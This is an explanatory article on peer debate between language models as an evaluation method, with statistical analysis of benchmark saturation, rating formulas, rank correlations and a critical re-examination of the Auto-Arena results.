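# Multi-round peer debate as a way of evaluating language models

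## One-shot tests, peer debates and how models are ranked

Multi-round peer debate is a way of comparing large language models. Two models answer the same question, criticise each other's answers and ask each other follow-up questions. A judge, usually another model, then reads the exchange and decides which did better. The wins and losses from many such contests between different pairs of models produce a ranking.

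Two research groups built debate systems as an alternative to the established ways of measuring a model, which are fixed tests with an answer key and votes by human users. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, had models question each other directly, and argued that this makes the gaps between them easier to see than a single answer does. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, gave two models opposite sides of an open question, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and had a judge model score the arguments.

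### One-shot tests

In one-shot question answering, a model answers each question once and is scored on that answer, with no follow-up. Most such tests are static benchmarks, meaning that every model faces the same fixed set of questions. A well-known example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions designed so that a web search would be of little help. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, one benchmarking company's run of the test, gives the model the question, four options, an instruction to reason step by step, and the required wording for the final choice. One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would allow someone to tell them apart. A short program finds the letter in the reply and compares it with the key. The program doesn't score the reasoning, so a lucky guess (a one-in-four chance) gets the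 same score as a correct derivation.

That simplicity is also the attraction. The test costs little, anyone can repeat it, and no judge's taste enters into the score.

One complaint against static tests is that the leading models now get nearly every question right. This ceiling effect reduces a test's separation, meaning its power to tell two models apart despite the noise in the results. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports GPQA Diamond scores of 65% for experts with doctorates, 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, and 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Vals AI's leaderboard of September 2026, the first-place model has 95.45% and the seventeenth has 92.42%, a difference of six questions. If we treat the test's 198 questions as a sample of those that could have been asked, a score of about 95% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so much of the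 order among those seventeen models may be luck. A few of the questions probably also contain mistakes, in which case even a perfect model would score below 100%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a test saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed on it. Beating human experts is not enough, since models may still differ clearly above the human level. GPQA Diamond seems to meet both conditions. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its composite index in September. Harder questions delay saturation, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

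This problem affects only the models at the top of the table. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scores 50.25% on Vals AI's run and GPT-3.5 scores 30.56%, a gap wide enough to rank them without a debate. This matters for interpreting the early debate experiments, because most of their models belonged to that generation and were far from the ceiling on a test like this one. Zhao and colleagues raised other objections in 2024: contamination, the cost of paying people to write questions, and the fact that an answer key cannot grade an open-ended reply.

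Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students an exam beforehand. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who haven't seen it. SWE-bench Verified is a static benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real bug report in public code. To test for contamination, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the task text word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this in one case when given only the task's ID.

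This is good evidence of exposure but weaker evidence about rankings. Contamination would not change the models' order if it raised every score equally, but it would create a false capability gap if it favoured one developer's models. OpenAI did find signs that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training. The same audit found serious defects, such as automatic checks that reject correct solutions, in 59.4% of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. When models score near a static benchmark's maximum, some of their remaining failures are therefore the benchmark's errors. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken as well.

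The obvious way to prevent contamination is to keep test questions or answers secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that 60% of its index is now based on tests with private questions or held-out answers, up from 40% in early September. Peer debate is an alternative, because a follow-up question that a model writes in reply to what its opponent has just said is unlikely to be in anyone's training data word for word.

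### What happens in a peer debate

Suppose a debate opens with the question of whether a bakery takes in more or less money if it raises its prices by 10% and sells 5% less bread as a result. Model A answers that it takes in 5% more, since 10 minus 5 is 5. Model B replies that the bakery does take in more, but only by 4.5%, because the two changes multiply (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). B then asks how far sales would have to fall to cancel out the gain from the higher price. In the third turn, A answers 10%. In the fourth, B points out that the bakery would then take in less than before, since 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, and gives the right figure, about 9.1%.

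Both models would have received full marks on a one-shot test that asked only "more or less?" The follow-up question showed that A adds percentages where it should multiply them. A one-shot test that asked for the amount would also have caught this error, which raises the question of how often debate finds something that a better-written question would have missed. The result also depended on B noticing the error, thinking of a question on which it would matter, and doing its own arithmetic correctly, and on the judge following that arithmetic. If B had been wrong but equally confident, a careless judge might still have given it the win.

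Designers of such systems usually have the models switch roles, so that B also answers and A also asks. Moniri and colleagues, whose debaters argue for assigned sides, hold two debates on every topic, swapping sides for the second, because one side may be easier to defend and the judge may favour whoever speaks first.

### Other uses of debate between models

Most research on debate between models scores the answer they reach rather than picking a winner. In multi-agent debate, proposed by Du and colleagues in 2023, several models (or several copies of one) answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the researchers score the final answer. If A had accepted B's correction about the bakery, a multi-agent debate would have succeeded, but the judge of a peer debate would still have had good reason to mark A down. Multi-agent debate has had mixed results. *Do LLM Debates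 Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) cites later studies in which the models settled on a shared misconception or did worse together than one model did alone.

Debate has also been proposed as a method for AI safety. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that two strong models could argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge would reach the truth on questions it could not have settled alone. Success depends on whether the judge gets the answer right, not on which debater is more capable. Khan and colleagues tested a version of the idea in 2024. According to Moniri and colleagues' summary, a debate between two well-informed strong models led weaker models, and people who lacked the information, to more truthful answers.

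Findings from these projects apply only partly to peer debate. A format could correct errors very well but rank the debaters poorly, for instance because both sides end up giving the same right answer.

In other schemes, several judge models debate which of the tested models' finished answers is better. This may make the verdict more reliable, but it cannot elicit anything more from the tested models. Auto-Arena holds a peer debate first and then a discussion among the judges, so its overall results reflect both.

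### Chatbot Arena and the rating formula

Researchers compare debate rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public leaderboard. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI lab uses it, and the company behind it has annualized revenue of $100 million from selling evaluations.

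A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. Most pairs of models have met only a few times, and the results can run in circles, with one model beating a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Ratings deal with this by giving every model i a single number R_i, chosen so that the difference between two numbers predicts the result when those models meet:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

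Two models with equal ratings each have a one-half probability of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives 10 to 1 odds. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the leaderboard, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503 for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. Leaving ties aside, that 24-point lead gives Gemini 4 Carbon a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)), or about 53.4%, of winning a contest with Claude Fable 5.2. Telling 53.4% from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 800 direct contests. Moniri and colleagues ran 50 for each pair of models, which is enough to detect only large gaps.

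The Elo system, which comes from chess, updates ratings after each contest. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the earlier ratings made the win unlikely. The Bradley-Terry method uses all the contests at once to find the ratings that make the observed results most probable, so the order of play doesn't matter. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for video games, tracks both an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. With any of these methods, only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 1000 to every rating would not change any prediction, and ratings from different leaderboards can't be compared.

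Arena's votes serve as a yardstick for three practical reasons. People bring their own prompts, so developers have no fixed set of questions to train on. Voting doesn't require reference answers, so it can cover letters, advice and stories as well as arithmetic. The votes are also numerous. In early September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 points, plus or minus 4, based on 72,099 votes.

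But Arena's votes record users' preferences, and Moniri and colleagues concede that users may choose the more convincing reply over the more factual one. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, consider such votes too subjective for measuring reasoning. Zhao and colleagues, who do treat Arena as trustworthy, noted in 2024 that most of its conversations were simple, a single round long and in English. If debate brings out abilities that a single exchange hides, as its advocates argue, its ranking should differ somewhat from one based mostly on single exchanges. Close agreement with Arena is therefore reassuring mainly because it rules out a ranking unrelated to quality as users see it. Arena also barely separates some of the top models. In the November list, only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth, which by the formula gives the higher-ranked model a 50.3% chance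 of being preferred.

### Comparing two rankings

To put a number on the agreement between two rankings, researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation. For each model, take the difference d between its places in the two rankings and square it. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Some papers print it as a percentage. Here is an invented case with five models:

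| Model | Place by votes | Place by debates | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| W | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Each swap of two neighbours has lowered ρ by 0.1. Larger moves lower it far more. If the debates had put Z first and kept the other four in their order, the squares would add up to 20 and ρ would be 0, although the two rankings would differ only in where they place Z. With nine models, a swap of two neighbours lowers ρ by a little under 0.02.

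## What it means for a difference in ability to become visible

A capability gap is a difference between two models in how well they can do some kind of task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from an unseen pool of every question someone could have asked. If model A would get 95% of that pool right and model B 90%, the gap is five percentage points, whether or not anyone has tested them.

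Separation is a test's power to tell two models apart. It is usually measured as the difference between their scores divided by the standard error of that difference, which is roughly how much the difference would vary if someone repeated the test with new questions. Using four times as many questions doubles this ratio, so a longer test improves separation even when the gap between the scores stays the same. A test can also separate models for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. If a judge prefers long answers, enough debates will reliably put the wordier model ahead.

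The claim that debate makes a gap more visible can mean three things:

- It takes fewer questions to tell two models apart.
- The ranking agrees better with an outside yardstick, such as Arena's votes.
- The debate brings out an ability that the first test never measured.

Each of these needs its own evidence, and a debate format could achieve one without the others.

### Telling two models apart with fewer questions

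Suppose A and B face the same questions, A gets 95% right, B gets 90% right, and one model's mistakes are independent of the other's. A sign test ignores the questions that both models pass or both fail. It counts only the splits, meaning the questions that exactly one of them passes. Two equally good models would each win about half of the splits, as in tosses of a fair coin. Here the chances are:

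Only A passes: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

Only B passes: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

So 14% of the questions are splits, and A wins 0.095/0.14 = 67.9% of them. The remaining problem is how many splits it takes to tell 67.9% from 50%. A two-sided test at 5% declares a winner only if equal models would produce such a lopsided count, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. If p is A's share of the splits, the number of splits needed is approximately

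m = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For p = 0.679 this gives 59 splits. Since only 14% of questions are splits, the test needs 59/0.14, or about 420 questions, more than twice as many as GPQA Diamond has.

Now add a follow-up question after each correct first answer, and let a model score only if it passes both. If A passes 80% of its follow-ups and B passes 50%, A scores on 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the questions and B on 0.90 × 0.50 = 45%. If both pass 60% of their follow-ups, the scores are 57% and 54%. The same steps then give:

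| Follow-ups passed | A scores | B scores | Only A scores | Only B scores | A's share of splits | Splits needed | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | 95% | 90% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 67.9% | 59 | about 420 |
| A 80%, B 50% | 76% | 45% | 41.8% | 10.8% | 79.5% | 20 | about 40 |
| A 60%, B 60% | 57% | 54% | 26.2% | 23.2% | 53.0% | 2,130 | about 4,300 |

Depending on its kind, a follow-up can cut the number of questions needed to tell the models apart to a tenth or multiply it by ten. When both models pass 60% of the time, the follow-up only adds noise, like a biased coin tossed after each correct answer. It shrinks the difference in scores from five points to three and raises the share of splits from 14% to 49%, with nearly as many going to B as to A. A follow-up therefore helps only if success on it depends strongly enough on the ability being measured. If B passes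 60% of its follow-ups, A has to pass about 67% before the two-part test does as well as the first question alone.

These figures are approximate. The exact version of the test has less power, according to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, so a cautious tester would ask somewhat more questions. The assumption that models make mistakes independently is also unrealistic, because they tend to fail on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two similar models' scores is typically about the variance of one model's score, whereas independent mistakes would make it about twice as large. Using the lower variance would roughly halve all three numbers in the last column without changing how they compare.

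The reduction in the second row occurs because the follow-up is a better question. As in the bakery example, asking the follow-up directly in a one-shot test would work as well, provided the models still passed it 80% and 50% of the time. Peer debate has an advantage here only if the exchange produces questions that a test writer would not have thought of, or that make no sense without the preceding answer.

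Harder questions do not always separate models better. In *ARENABENCHER*, Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite questions from existing tests and kept the versions on which a pool of six small models did worst. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the best model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.6%, and the models' average distance from their mean score shrank from 15.2 points to 12.2. The researchers claim better separation in the abstract, but with the default settings the spread narrowed on all three tests they used.

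Other ways to reduce noise take less computation. One is to ask each question several times and average the results, because a model often answers the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, on which two models' overall scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models task by task lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. A fair trial of debate would compare it with a one-shot test that uses as many model calls.

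The turns of one debate aren't independent observations, since they share a topic and often the same misunderstanding. Miller found this problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one test, the standard error tripled once he accounted for the shared passages, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. Counting every round of a debate as a separate observation therefore makes the difference between models look more certain than it is.

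Many published comparisons include score gaps too small to show which model is better. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for testing such gaps, reanalysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent ranks were not statistically significant. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, reports that its top five fine-tuned systems would have to differ by 3.6 points to be distinguishable under a strict 1% test, but the largest difference among them is 2.8.

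### Agreeing better with an outside yardstick

A test can rank models much as similar tests do and still separate them poorly. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured these two properties separately for 15 tests and 11 models. ARC, a set of school science questions, tied for the highest average rank correlation (Kendall's) with similar tests, at 0.79, but had the lowest score for telling models apart, at 0.11. The mathematics competition AIME 2024 had the lowest correlation, 0.52, and one of the highest separation scores, 0.74.

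A weakness in the separation score may explain part of this. The score counts any difference of more than two percentage points as meaningful, however short the test. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. Some of its apparent separation could be luck, which would also lower its agreement with other tests. But a test can do well on both separation and agreement, as OmniMath, a larger set of competition problems, did.

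A test can also agree closely with another ranking without reliably separating models of similar ability. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the ranking from MT-Bench, an early test scored by a judge model, had a rank correlation of 89.9% with Chatbot Arena. On a measure that accounts for the uncertainty of both rankings, agreement was only 22.6%. A test can achieve a high correlation by placing the strong models in the top half of the table and the weak ones in the bottom half, even if the order within each half is mostly noise. Zhao and colleagues relied on agreement with Arena when they compared their system's results with and without the debate, so this limitation applies to their evidence too.

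When a new format changes how models rank, the change alone doesn't show which ranking is better. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a Mistral model rose from fifth of six on the original GSM8K to third on the rewritten version because it lost far fewer points than the others. The others may have memorised some of the original questions, or the rewriting may have changed what the questions test. An outside measure could help decide between these explanations, but only if there is independent reason to trust it on this ability.

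### Revealing an ability the first test never measured

The most ambitious version of the claim is that debate measures an ability that one-shot tests don't, such as defending a position or planning several moves ahead. Two models could then differ in a debate even if no number of one-shot questions would distinguish them.

Results from existing tests give some reason to doubt that differently named tests measure different abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation among frontier models. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the rest.

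Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested more directly whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by intended concept, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge". If these were distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The study excluded all multi-turn benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether conversation draws on a separate ability.

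If debate reveals differences in ability that one-shot tests miss, two debate tests with different topics and judges should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with one-shot tests. The topics and judges should differ because Desai and colleagues found that tests sharing a format sometimes agreed more closely than tests of the same concept. Two debate rankings that use the same judge might agree only because of that judge's preferences. A difference between a debate ranking and a one-shot ranking is weak evidence by itself, since noise would also produce one.

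In the worked example, if B passes only half of its follow-ups because it gives in to any objection, 40 questions will still separate it from A. The difference between the two models will be real, but it may not be a difference in reasoning.

### Why a question about a weak point can be worth more

Wang points out that interviewers learn a good deal from a few hard questions because they can examine how the candidate reached the answer and whether it seems memorised. A typical model test involves a lot of work for each question but records only whether the answer was right. He suggests that small, hard tests will need to get more information out of each question.

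Computerised adaptive testing, which predates language models, does this by choosing the questions well. The simplest version gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is Arena's rating formula with the question in place of the opponent and a different unit. The information one answer gives about θ is P(1 − P). It is greatest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing, and approaches zero when the result is almost certain. At a 95% chance of passing it is 0.0475, so one question at even odds gives about as much information as five questions this easy.

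In the procedure described by *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), the program starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, asks the most informative question for that level, updates the estimate and repeats until the remaining uncertainty is small enough. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this to language models. It cut the number of questions needed from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by a factor of 50, according to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026).

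An attentive opponent could do something similar. Before model A says anything about the bakery, it looks likely to pass any simple question on percentages, so asking one would reveal little. A then adds two percentages that it should have multiplied, which may be a slip or a sign that it misunderstands the subject. An easy question on which adding and multiplying give different results is now informative, because the answer will help to show which.

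An examiner looks for questions that a model has about an even chance of passing, but a debater trying to win does best with questions that its opponent will almost certainly fail. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between their own search, which looks for questions that a model passes about half the time, and adversarial attacks, which look for failures. If A has already failed four questions on compound percentages, a fifth from B adds little to anyone's estimate of A's ability, though it may well help B win over the judge.

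### The cost of asking each model something different

Adaptive tests can compare models that answered different questions because the testers already know how hard each question is from many earlier models' answers. A follow-up question in a peer debate is new, and usually only one model ever answers it, so its difficulty usually can't be estimated this way.

Under the formula above, a model that passes 50% of questions at one level of difficulty will pass 73% of questions that are one unit easier. Two equally able models could therefore score 50% and 73% because one faced easier questions. Within a single debate, A answers B's questions and B answers A's, so the two can't be compared question by question, as the sign test requires. A model may also win because it asks good questions or because it answers well, and the result alone won't show which. Designers may want to reward both skills.

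Having every model debate every other makes the comparison somewhat fairer, because all of them then face nearly the same opponents. Each opponent can still ask different models different questions. Giving both debaters the same follow-up question would restore the direct comparison, but one of them might then be asked about a weakness it doesn't have.

A more thorough remedy is to place each new question on a common scale. When Wang and colleagues write questions for one particular model, they also put them to nine reference models, 40 times each, and estimate the difficulty from the 360 answers. They then fix the scale with a bank of anchor questions of known difficulty. The quick adaptive estimate of a model's ability can still go wrong when the bank has too few questions at the right level. In a test of whether models stick to a correct answer under pressure, the quick estimate of one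 strong model's ability was 1.78, while the estimate from the full set of anchor questions was 3.13. Peer debate has no anchor questions, so its results can't be checked in this way.

Tailored questions also change what a score represents. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, warns that an adaptively chosen subset may no longer represent the whole test. In debate, a model with one serious weakness may look worse than a model with many small ones, even if it makes fewer mistakes in ordinary use, because an opponent can find and exploit the serious weakness more easily.

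### What the case for peer debate assumes

In the worked example, the two models' pass rates on the useful follow-up, 80% and 50%, were assumed. Real debates can work like that only if four premises hold.

1. Follow-ups defeat memorised answers. A model that has memorised the answer to a well-known question should have trouble when asked to apply it to a changed case. This fails if the obvious follow-ups are as common in training data as the question itself, or if a model that did memorise the answer can also reason its way through the follow-up.

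2. Opponents can find real weak points. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASK-E*, let a model put four mathematics questions to each of two others and then write a final question that exactly one of them would solve. The best questioner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed this in 44.9% of sessions. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because either solver could be the one that succeeds, and two identical models that each pass a question half the time will split on it in half of all attempts. The questioner here also saw both models' answers and had nothing to gain from either one losing.

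3. Failure under challenge reflects weak reasoning. The alternative is deference, in which a model gives up a correct answer because someone objects, without a good reason. Users may care about deference too, but a test that mixes it with reasoning can't show which of two models reasons better.

4. The judge sees the difference. The example assumed perfect marking. If the judge instead marked one answer in five wrongly at random, the 40 questions would become about 110. More questions can make up for random mistakes, but not for a judge that consistently favours one model's style.

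## A complete peer debate system and the test of its central claim

Zhao and colleagues built Auto-Arena, a system that writes questions, runs debates, judges them and ranks the models. They then ran it again without the debates and concluded that debates make the gaps between models "more visible and robust to judges". The experiments date from 2024 and used models of that period, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2. The final paper appeared in 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

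### From the opening question to the verdict

A model called the examiner writes the opening questions, five in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. It is prompted to write varied and difficult questions that a real user might ask. Many of them would be easy for a model of 2026, such as finding the factor by which a cube's side grows when its volume triples (the cube root of 3, about 1.44) or writing a marketing plan for a sustainable fashion company.

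Two models then debate each question using four actions. A model uses *think* to plan without the opponent seeing, *respond* to answer a question, *criticize* to point out flaws in the opponent's answers, and *raise* to ask a follow-up question. Under the prompt's instructions, the follow-up question should target the opponent's weaknesses, be one the opponent could fail, and have a short answer.

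The format comes from Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-against-one style used in American debating competitions. There are three rounds:

| Round | Model | What it does | Word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Answers the examiner's question | 300 |
| 1 | B | Criticises A's answer and asks a follow-up | 300 |
| 1 | A | Answers the follow-up | 300 |
| 2 | B | Answers the examiner's question | 300 |
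| 2 | A | Criticises B's answer and asks a follow-up | 300 |
| 2 | B | Answers the follow-up | 300 |
| 3 | A | Criticises B's earlier answers and asks a follow-up | 300 |
| 3 | B | Answers, criticises A's earlier answers and asks a follow-up | 600 |
| 3 | A | Answers the follow-up | 300 |

Each model answers three questions, criticises its opponent twice and asks two questions, with 1,500 words in all. The system randomly picks which model is A. The limit is 300 words, or 400 for writing, role-play, coding and the humanities. Private thoughts count towards the limit, and the system cuts off anything longer. Zhao and colleagues set these limits because judge models tend to prefer longer answers.

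A committee of five models reads the debate. Each judge explains its view and votes for A, B or a tie. The judges then read one another's verdicts and vote again, and the majority decides. On mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, the strongest judge first writes a reference answer for the committee.

The judges' prompt tells them to choose the assistant that follows instructions and answers questions better. It doesn't tell them to reward a good follow-up question or a sharp criticism, although Zhao and colleagues list strategy and criticism among the abilities that debate tests. A model that asks good questions therefore benefits mainly if its opponent answers them badly.

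The committee consists of the five highest-ranked models, excluding the two debaters and any model from the same family as either. With only nine contestants, this leaves six or seven candidates for five seats, so some fairly weak models had to serve as judges.

### From verdicts to a ranking

Auto-Arena uses a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess, in which players meet opponents of similar standing and not everyone plays everyone. With n models, each one meets log₂(n) others, rounded up. In a tournament of nine models, each meets four of the other eight and debates each of those four 40 times. The tournament takes about 720 debates, instead of the 1,440 needed if every pair met, but it is somewhat less fair because the models face different opponents.

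The system uses a ranking of the models to pair them and to choose the judges. Before it has any results, it ranks the models by their scores on the knowledge test MMLU. After each round of pairings, it recalculates the ratings and uses them to choose the next opponents and judges. It computes the final ratings with the Bradley-Terry method.

Adding a new model works the same way. When Zhao and colleagues entered Llama 3 70B, its first opponent was Qwen 1.5, the model with the nearest MMLU score. Llama 3 won, and its rating rose above GPT-4 Turbo's. It then lost to GPT-4 Turbo, faced Command R+ and Claude 3 Haiku, and finished second. A new model's early rating can evidently depend heavily on one opponent.

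### The results of 2024

Zhao and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's English-language ratings as their yardstick. They began with nine models, each from the top 30 of Arena's leaderboard and with more than 10,000 votes, and later added six newer ones. They ran the tests without debates or without committee discussion only on the nine. These were the rank correlations with Arena:

| Method | Nine models | Fifteen models |
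|---|---|---|
| Auto-Arena | 91.67% | 92.14% |
| Auto-Arena without committee discussion | 88.33% | – |
| Auto-Arena without debates | 86.67% | – |
| Arena-Hard | 85.71% | 45.36% |
| MT-Bench | 82.86% | 88.73% |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 82.14% | 76.32% |
| MMLU | 56.36% | 46.20% |
| GPQA | 36.84% | 62.86% |
| OpenLLM Leaderboard | −15.39% | 32.50% |

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, like MT-Bench, use a judge model to score answers to a fixed set of questions. The OpenLLM Leaderboard averages several static benchmarks. Auto-Arena came first in both columns without human-written questions or human votes.

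Its lead over the other tests is less certain than it appears from the table. With nine models and no ties, Σd² is always even, so the possible correlations are 1/60 apart. The figures for Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval match none of these values, but they do match values possible with six to eight models. Some of the nine models probably had no published score on those tests. If so, the methods in the first column ranked different sets of models.

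The correlations also depend heavily on which models are included. Arena-Hard drops from second place among the methods to second from last when the six newer models are added. *Auto Arena of LLMs* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, reported a correlation of 89.3% between the OpenLLM Leaderboard and Arena on seven models, while the final version reported −15.39% on nine. Revised benchmark scores may explain part of the change, but adding two models can hardly have made the benchmark so much worse at measuring ability.

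Zhao and colleagues also ran a tournament in Chinese among 11 models. Seven were on Arena's Chinese-language leaderboard, and for those the correlation between the tournament and the leaderboard was 92.86%. In the early version, SenseChat-5, a Chinese model, rose from tenth place in English to second in Chinese, while Llama 3 70B fell from fourth to tenth. Auto-Arena seems to detect large differences in language ability, though a one-shot test in Chinese probably would too.

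### How much nine models can show

The claim about debate depends on the five points between 86.67% and 91.67%. With nine models, n(n² − 1)/6 is 120, so

ρ = 1 − Σd²/120

The debates raised the correlation from 86.67% to 91.67%, which corresponds to a drop in the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) from 16 to 10. Putting two models that are neighbours in both rankings into Arena's order lowers Σd² by 2, so three such swaps would account for the entire improvement. A single swap could also be enough, because if the system ranks two models fourth and fifth, and Arena ranks them seventh and fourth, exchanging them lowers Σd² by 6.

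Such swaps can easily happen by chance. A model that would beat its neighbour in 55% of debates in the long run still has about a one-in-five chance of losing a 40-debate match, ignoring ties. Zhao and colleagues give a single figure for each condition, so their results don't show how much the ranking would change if they ran the same tournament again.

A confidence interval gives a rough idea of a different uncertainty, the one that comes from having picked these nine models rather than others. Correlations near 1 have lopsided errors, because they can fall much further than they can rise. The usual remedy is to convert the correlation to another scale, on which the errors are roughly symmetrical:

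z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), with a standard error of about √(1.06/(n − 3))

For ρ = 0.917 and n = 9, z is 1.57 and its standard error is 0.42. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.74 to 2.39, which converts back to an approximate 95% interval for ρ of 0.63 to 0.98. The result without debates, 0.867, falls well inside this interval, as do almost all the figures for the other judge-scored tests.

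The formula is unreliable with so few models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of leaderboards for AI agents, treats intervals based on six or seven models as exploratory only. Larger samples give narrower intervals. For *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a small benchmark for search systems, comparisons with three larger benchmarks on 18 to 24 models gave intervals with lower ends between 0.88 and 0.92, though the correlations themselves were also very high. For Auto-Arena's fifteen models, the formula gives an interval of 0.77 to 0.97, which includes MT-Bench's 88.73%.

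The choice of test material also affects the results. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies, reports a correlation of 0.92 between its ranking of 12 models and their ranking on real cases. Leaving out two cases, both about American banks, lowered the correlation to 0.73.

Comparing the two intervals for Auto-Arena would overstate the uncertainty about the gain from debate, because the rankings with and without debates cover the same models and are measured against the same reference. Much of the error is therefore shared and cancels out. But almost all of it would have to cancel for the gain to be statistically significant. Even if the errors in the two correlations were correlated at 0.9, the gain would be about 1.3 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

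### A much larger effect in the first version

The early version of the paper reported a much larger effect. On seven models, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 96.4% with debates and 50.0% without them, which corresponds to Σd² of 2 and 28. On the nine models, the gap shrank from 46.4 points to 5, mainly because the correlation without debates was much higher. A gap of the original size would have been hard to dismiss as the result of a few chance swaps in the ranking.

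The two additional models can't explain this by themselves. Removing models from a pair of rankings never increases Σd², so two rankings of nine models with a sum of 16 can't contain rankings of seven with a sum of 28. If the nine include the original seven, as they appear to, then either the system without debates put those seven in a different order the second time, or Arena's own order had changed. New questions, different judges or noise could each have changed the system's order. The estimated benefit of debate fell by about nine-tenths between the two versions of the experiment.

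### Follow-up questions or just more text?

Even if the five-point gain is real, it doesn't show that the follow-up questions produced it. In the runs without debates, the committee saw one answer from each model, usually of up to 300 words, while in a full debate it saw up to 1,500 words from each. The committee could have judged the models more accurately just because it read more of their work.

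The criticism is another possible cause. If A makes an arithmetic error in its first answer and B points it out, a judge that would have overlooked the error can now see it. The debate has helped the judge notice evidence that was already in A's first answer.

Separating these explanations would take several more comparisons. The first could give each model five unrelated questions of 300 words each, to match the length of a debate. Another could ask both models a stock follow-up, such as a request for more detail. A third could add the opponents' criticism to the first answers but leave out the follow-up questions. If full debates still agreed with Arena better than all three did, that would be strong evidence that the targeted questions improve agreement.

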